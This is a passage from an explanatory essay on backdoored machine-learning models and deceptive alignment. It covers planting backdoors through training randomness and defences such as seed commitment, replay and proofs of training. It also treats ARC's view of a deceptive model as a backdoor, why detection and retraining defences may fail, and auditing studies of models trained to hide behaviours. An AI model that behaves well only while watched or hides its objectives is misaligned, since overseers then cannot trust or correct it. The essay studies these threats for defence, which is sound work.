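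Eve might still claim that her machines had crashed and ask for a new seed. That would hardly help her plant either of the backdoors above, because an honest seed has a negligible chance of giving her a usable secret. But it would help her get borderline filings passed. If honest training runs pass a favored customer's filing half the time, and Eve trains models from ten honest seeds, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will pass it. The model she delivers contains no planted structure, and replaying its training would confirm that she followed the program. To prevent this, the authority should make Eve restart from the old seed.

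The defender also needs to check the generator that expands the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that a US standards agency approved before cryptographers discovered a backdoor in it.

### Fixing the data and the code first

Eve shouldn't be able to change the program or the data after she sees the seed. Otherwise she might try many small variations, such as leaving out a few filings, and keep the model that treats her customer best. She could then choose among honest-looking models just as she could with extra seeds.

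The authority can rule this out by publishing a fingerprint of the data, the code and all the settings before the seed exists. The fingerprint is a string of perhaps 256 bits, and changing a single filing changes it. The parties then wait for a public random number at a time they announced in advance, and Eve starts training. Making the fingerprint takes one pass through the data, which is very little compute compared with training.

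Fingerprints show only that nobody has changed the files since the authority published them. An attacker could have poisoned the data earlier. If Eve also wrote the program, it might plant a backdoor even when her machines run it exactly as written. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than cost. Verification can protect a client who needs only computing power, but a client who also relies on the provider's expertise is much harder to protect.

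### Replaying the run

The authority can rule out these backdoors in the cosine networks and the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues without a full replay. All of the tampering is in the first layer's random numbers, which training never changes, so the authority can regenerate them from the seed and compare them with Eve's. The clothing network has about 200,000 of these weights, which an ordinary computer can generate in well under a second. The authority should require an exact match, since any tolerance would leave Eve room to adjust the numbers.

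In most modern networks, training changes every layer, so the authority can't recover the initial weights from the finished model and has to repeat the training, which takes about as much computing as the original run. An authority that could afford this would have had little reason to hire Eve, though several clients who use the same model could share the cost.

Spot checks take less computation than a full replay. Eve saves the weights at 1,000 evenly spaced points during training and publishes a fingerprint of each saved state. The authority then replays a random selection of the stretches between them. If Eve tampered with 50 of the stretches, replaying 59 catches her about 95% of the time, with 6% of the computation. But if she tampered with only one, perhaps by swapping in different weights, the authority would have to replay 950 to be equally confident. It should always include the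 first stretch, where the program draws the initial weights.

Rounding makes it difficult to replay training exactly. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences can grow over a long run. The authority can require hardware and software that always add in the same order, which may slow training. Or it can accept small mismatches, which lets Eve make changes that stay within the tolerance.

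### Proofs of training

A cryptographic proof can let the authority verify the training run without replaying it. Along with the weights, Eve's computers produce a proof that running the program on the data, both matching their published fingerprints, with the agreed seed results in exactly these weights. Checking the proof takes much less work than training, and a false claim fails the check with high probability. Unlike spot checks, a proof covers every step of the run, so even a single tampered step would very likely be caught.

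Eve has to pay for the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, though they hoped the technology would mature. Training may already be the project's largest cost, and the proof would multiply it. If proving took 100 times as much computing as training, proving a $1 million run would cost another $100 million.

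A proof that the model was trained with the agreed seed prevents an attacker from inserting a backdoor through the choice of randomness or by editing the weights directly. It doesn't protect against poisoned data or a malicious training program, because the proof would be just as valid if either were used.

### Training the model further

A client who has already accepted a model without any of these checks has fewer options. Averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input works however the backdoor got in, but the guarantee covers only very small changes to the input. The client could also train the model a little more on its own data and hope that this disrupts the backdoor.

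Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can make any backdoor survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. This is the usual way to train a network, and it repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces some measure of error. The trainer can convert any neural network into one that computes exactly the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever measure of error the client uses. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor, and the conversion takes time proportional to the network's size.

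The theorem doesn't guarantee that the conversion is hidden. If training on new data changes no weights, the client has good reason to be suspicious. Most versions of the signature backdoor survive further training even without the conversion. Ordinary inputs never contain a valid signature, so training on them doesn't push gradient descent to change the part of the network that checks for one.

A trainer who controls only the random numbers can't rebuild the network like this, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoors in the randomness can survive further training. The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues partly answers this for their own networks. It holds for any training of the later layers that meets the second condition, so the backdoor survives further training of this kind as long as the first layer stays fixed. Training the first layer as well would probably destroy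 the backdoor, which depends on a very precise numerical coincidence among that layer's weights. For backdoors in general, AISI's research agenda still lists removal by further training as an open problem.

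## What a record of training adds, and what it means for deceptive alignment

In every case so far, someone planted the backdoor on purpose. A deceptively aligned model could come out of ordinary training, with clean data, untampered random numbers and no attacker. Suppose the tax authority trains a capable AI system to review filings, and the system does the job well throughout training. It may simply have learned to do the job, or it may have learned to reason about whether it is still in training and to do the job only while it concludes that it is. If all its training filings carry dates up to 2025, a filing dated 2027 is a cue that training is over.

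The Alignment Research Center treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The parts of the detection game correspond as follows:

| Runtime detection game | Deceptive alignment |
| --- | --- |
| Input distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates on all inputs |
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptive model |
| Trigger x* | An input with cues that training is over |
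| Attacker | The training process |

No one in the right-hand column intends harm, so treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption. The Center acknowledges that an attacker without limits always wins, but that any particular limit may be unrealistic for a training process. Christiano and colleagues point out that runtime detection does suit the problem, because a developer can monitor a deployed model and step in when a trigger arrives.

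### How often the two models could differ

The voting defense works when ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions disagree, is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The Center argues that a deceptive model would meet this condition, because a model that misbehaved more often would misbehave many times during training, and training would correct it.

The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which for neural networks is similar to the VC dimension, d. For example, a network with a billion parameters and a VC dimension of a billion would have 20 billion training examples at 20 per parameter. If the deceptive model departs from the cooperative one on one input in a million, there are about 20,000 chances to correct it during training. If it departs on one input in a billion, which is 1/d, there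 are still about 20.

This gives ε the right order of magnitude, but the constants in the guarantee are slightly too large. A model that slips about once in the whole run has an ε of 1 in 20 billion. The vote's proven success rate, 1 − 15dε, is then 25%, which is worse than guessing. The guarantee beats guessing only when the expected number of slips in the run is below about two thirds.

Training also corrects only the behavior it penalizes. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers can't tell harmful ones from good ones, the model can keep giving harmful answers, even frequently.

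A different problem arises when the cue never occurs in training. A filing dated 2027, for example, has probability zero under D, so a model that misbehaves only on such filings has an ε of 0. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but the theorem doesn't protect the defender because the game draws its triggers from D and so never includes such a filing.

### Why relearning may fail

In the game, the trigger is a random input, so a relearned function probably gives the right output on it. A deceptive model's triggers depend instead on the model's own reasoning about its situation, and the Center concludes that the voting defense exploits a flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive alignment.

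Relearning also relies on new models turning out cooperative when the defender trains them on the suspect model's answers, but the worry about deceptive alignment is that training tends to produce deceptive models. Suppose each retrained model independently has a 60% chance of misbehaving on a given trigger in the same way as the suspect. With 1,400 votes, the chance that the majority gives the cooperative answer is less than one in a trillion. If the chance of misbehaving is 40% instead, the majority will almost certainly give the cooperative answer. Voting therefore amplifies whatever tendency the training has. It helps if deception is an accident of particular runs, or if each deceptive model responds to different cues, and it makes things worse if most runs produce models that misbehave on the same triggers.

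Nobody knows which of these is the case. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the Center's research, raises the possibility that very capable models will game their training however developers set up the details. If so, it argues, no method of adjusting the training process would succeed.

Other ways of favoring "normal" functions over strange ones may have the same problem. The Center notes that many of them might favor deception, because they tend to favor general strategies over collections of special rules, and pursuing a goal by reasoning about consequences is a deep and general strategy. Christiano and colleagues prefer averaging over nearby functions to the vote, but they expect similar issues there too.

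### Looking for the mechanism

A mechanistic defense, such as the depth check for decision trees, examines how the model arrived at its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a system that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The system may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a defense can distinguish them only by how the system arrived at it.

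Christiano and colleagues expect such defenses to transfer better. If a method could find the mechanism a deceptive model uses to detect whether it is in training, it would not matter that the trigger isn't random or that retraining would produce another deceptive model. They hope to exploit the fact that this mechanism is active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs.

An example from Mark Xu, one of Christiano's co-authors, suggests that this may be harder than it sounds. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an AI system that constantly checks, "Will I get away with murder?" The answer is always no in training, but one day in deployment it is yes. The check runs on every input, so a defense that flags unusual activity wouldn't flag it. Only the answer "yes" and its consequences are rare. Read's formula has the same problem on a small scale, because every gate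 receives ordinary values when the input is the trigger, and only the combination is unusual.

If a model runs a check all the time, a defender who found and understood that check could conclude that the model is deceptive without waiting for a trigger. This would be static detection, and it would take much more understanding of the network than measuring how rare some internal value is.

Christiano and colleagues concede that they have few examples of mechanistic defenses. Obfuscation is also a threat to any method that reads the model.

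### A record that contains the key

The proof of the obfuscation theorem also suggests a remedy. A defender who holds the attacker's secret key K can compute the original function's answer on the given input and compare it with the suspect circuit's. The answers match on every input if the coin came up heads, and differ on x* if it came up tails. The defender never errs, and needs only one extra evaluation and no understanding of the obfuscated code.

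A defender with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. Having it from the start saves nearly all of that computation.

Christiano and colleagues draw an analogy with trained models. They note that a developer worried about deceptive alignment has the whole training process, including the data, as well as the finished weights, and suggest that this may be enough to detect a trigger even if the model is obfuscated.

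Other parts of the attacker's work would help the defender too, besides the key. The attacker's program before obfuscation has x* written into it, so a defender who saw it could look for the exception. A working copy of f would also be enough, even if obfuscated, because the defender only needs to compare its answer on the given input with the backdoored circuit's. For a model that someone tampered with late in training, a state saved just before the tampering could serve as the copy of f. The comparison would be less conclusive than with the circuit, because the rest of the training would also have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the tampering.

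### When a complete record reveals nothing

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that a training record defeats obfuscation in trained models, or a proof that it does not. Informal reasoning can answer part of the question.

Suppose Eve writes the obfuscated circuit before the recorded run, which only loads it, translates it into a neural network using random numbers, and saves the result. The record is complete and accurate, but it doesn't help a fast defender. Anyone who has the circuit can repeat the translation with fresh random numbers and produce a record that looks just like the real one. So if a fast defender could win with the real record, another could win without it by generating its own, which the obfuscation theorem rules out.

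The usefulness of a training record depends on how far back it goes. A developer who fine-tunes a model downloaded from someone else can record every step of the fine-tuning, but that record begins with finished weights of unknown origin.

In ordinary training from scratch, the record has no such gap. It begins with the data, code and random numbers, which determine every later state of the model (apart from the rounding problems that make exact replay difficult). A defender who has all three can recompute those states by running the training again. Saved intermediate states spare the defender that computation, which may be enormous in practice, but they add nothing in the theory because training is itself a polynomial-time procedure. The formal question is therefore what a fast defender can do with the data, code and random numbers.

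A mechanism could stay hidden even from a defender who has every ingredient of training. If a program produces a large number N by multiplying two secret primes, a record of the computation contains the primes. If the program instead draws the 2,000 binary digits of N at random, the record is just as complete, but it usually doesn't help anyone find the prime factors, because the program never computed them. An attacker who obfuscates a program must have had the readable version at some point, so a complete record would contain it. But training adjusts millions or billions of weights a little at a time, and an unreadable mechanism could form without a readable version ever existing.

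A record of training may also lack an original function to compare the final model against. In the circuit construction, f exists before f*, so a full record of the attacker's work would include f. Training that produces a deceptive model, however, may never have produced a cooperative one of equal ability. An early checkpoint may be too weak to deceive anyone, but it is also too weak to use for comparison, because it disagrees with the final model on many inputs for reasons unrelated to deception.

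The training record lets a defender rerun the training with one change, such as leaving out a group of documents, altering a setting or choosing another seed, and see whether the model's answer on a suspicious input changes. This could expose behavior that came from a few documents or an unlucky seed. But if deception appears in nearly every version of the run, the comparison fails for the same reason as the vote, because the retrained model will probably be deceptive too.

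### Four changes to the game

The Center proposed four variants of its game that replace the random trigger with another restriction on the attacker, or give the defender more help.

In one variant, the original function must be learned from a dataset. If the attacker can also alter a fraction of that dataset, this becomes the poisoning problem, for which Hanneke and colleagues had already found the best achievable error when some rule fits all the true labels. If the attacker works only through labels, the lemma from Kaneko also removes the obstacle from obfuscation. But a defender needs labeled triggers to use that lemma, and deceptive alignment supplies none, because no training example needs to show the model misbehaving after training.

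Another variant lets the attacker choose any trigger that meets a formal condition, and checking that condition takes a lot of computation. The condition represents evidence that training is over. If checking took little computation, the defender could flag every input that met the condition.

How much this variant helps the defender depends on how much computation the check takes. Suppose ordinary inputs are random strings of 200 bits, and a string meets the condition if a certain pseudorandom generator can produce it from a 100-bit seed. A defender with unlimited time can try all 2^100 seeds and will almost never raise a false alarm. A fast defender can't tell such a string from a random one, so the attacker can pick one as the trigger and then puncture and obfuscate as before. The original proof seems to carry over, except that its first comparison, between a random input and the trigger,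 now relies on the generator. This sketch suggests that defense in this variant is easy with unlimited time and can be infeasible for a fast defender. The more interesting cases lie in between, where a defender could run the check occasionally but not on every input.

The Center also suggests limiting the attacker's computing budget, which is realistic because training has a budget too. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time would not stop the obfuscation attack, since every step of it runs in polynomial time. The budget would have to be too small for obfuscation, or much smaller than the defender's. Today's obfuscation methods are so slow that a realistic budget would rule them out, but it might not rule out an attack that uses private puncturable functions, which needs less computation.

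In the remaining variant, the defender sees the attacker's computation, which is analogous to observing the training process. Taken literally, this makes the game too easy, because the attacker starts by choosing f. A full record of the computation therefore includes f, and the defender can run it on the given input. A version closer to deceptive alignment would show the defender how f* was produced by a process that never computed f. No theorem about such a game appears to have been published.

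### Explaining a model while it trains

The Center has a more specific idea of how to use the training process. Instead of explaining a finished network from scratch, a defender would build up an explanation alongside it and update the explanation whenever training updates the weights. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues for this in steps:

1. Suppose an explanation of a model's behavior needs no more parameters than the model. If the developer found the model by trying out every possibility, finding the explanation the same way would take no longer.
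2. Suppose instead that the developer improved the model through many small random changes. If each one requires only an equally small change to the explanation, the two searches can proceed side by side.
3. Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but an argument that covers small random changes could plausibly extend to it.

The post itself gives a counterexample to the assumption in the first step. The Game of Life simulates a grid of cells using rules that fit into perhaps 200 bits. Some regularities in it occur only because of particular moving patterns, and describing such a pattern may take more bits than the rules, which would make the explanation larger than the model. The post argues that these patterns matter only if they turn up often when the simulation runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find them.

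It is a conjecture that something like this works for every model, and the Center says in the post that it has neither a strong argument for it nor a compelling counterexample. The argument also depends on training having found the model by search. If someone wrote an obfuscated program directly into the weights, there would be no series of small changes for the explanation to follow.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former researcher at the Center, argues that a limited explanation of a network has to leave out most of the countless facts that nobody needs to explain. Scheming during training doesn't improve the model's performance, so it is unclear why a method that explains good performance would use any of its capacity to explain scheming.

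In a 2026 reply on the same page, a researcher who had returned to the Center wrote that the plan no longer depends on choosing what to explain. The aim is now to learn, over the course of training, a single explanation that helps answer typical questions about the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion. Simple facts about the world, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", would count as given. "This model always behaves nicely" could not count as given, because it is about as complicated as the model.

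*Mechanistic Probability Estimation* describes the corresponding research target. A method learns a string of advice in parallel with training, using the same computing budget, and must then estimate properties of the trained network at least as well as testing it on random samples would. Meeting this target would give a precise sense in which access to training helps, but it has not yet been achieved.

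### Audits with the training data

Experiments can show how much access to the training data helps an auditor. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which investigators had to identify the hidden objective of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) builds on that idea by comparing automated auditors with and without the training data. It considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its language models and wants to catch harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the fine-tuned model.

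The experiment used eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with benign fine-tuning. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, audited each one 20 times with each set of tools and assigned a risk score from 0 to 10 in every audit. The table gives the share of harmful cases it caught when the risk-score cutoff allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of benign audits. The last column is a ranking score that doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is 1 if harmful models always score higher than benign ones and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

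| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.56 |
| A standard test for harmful answers | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.76 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.85 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.79 |
| Training data, questions and a harm test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.87 |
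| All of the tools in the row above, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.81 |

The detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so 1% is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the auditor with the most tools caught 6.2% of harmful cases instead of 56.2%. The ranking score is steadier, and by that measure the data alone did about as well as the full set of tools. The experiment doesn't isolate what the data add for a well-equipped auditor, because every auditor with both questions and a harm test also had the data.

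One of the attacks uses a cipher much like the secret key in the circuit construction. The attacker taught the model the cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in it, so ordinary questions did not reveal the attack. In a published example, the auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, then sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions to both the fine-tuned model and the earlier model it was trained from. The fine-tuned model complied, while the earlier one gave a confused reply. The auditor had found the key in the training data and used the earlier model as the original function.

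The data were much less revealing in another attack. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number sequences that a misaligned model had generated. The sequences contained no readable hint of misalignment, but training on such sequences can still make a model misaligned. This is a practical case of a training record that doesn't go back far enough, because it leaves out the model that generated the numbers.

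*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, does not test whether giving an investigator the training data helps, which is the comparison that matters most here. It contains 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and extra training not to admit to it. An investigating agent tried to identify the behavior with 13 different sets of tools, and could submit ten guesses at the end. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

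The benchmark shows that how a model acquired a behavior affects how easily an auditor can find it. Some models had learned their behavior from 40,000 documents that described it, and others from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the auditing agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from descriptions. The same tool brought only modest gains on models that had learned from demonstrations, and those gains largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Knowing just which method the trainer had used would therefore help an auditor judge how much to trust a clean result. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the training data, so other researchers could repeat the audits with an agent that can read it.

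In both studies, someone had chosen data to produce the bad behavior, and in most cases an auditor could find signs of it in the data by looking in the right place. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have trained only on ordinary tasks and feedback. Even with a complete record of that training, an auditor who searched the data for examples of deception could find none. The auditor would have to work out what the training as a whole had rewarded, or look for the change across successive checkpoints of the model. Neither study tested an auditor on either task.
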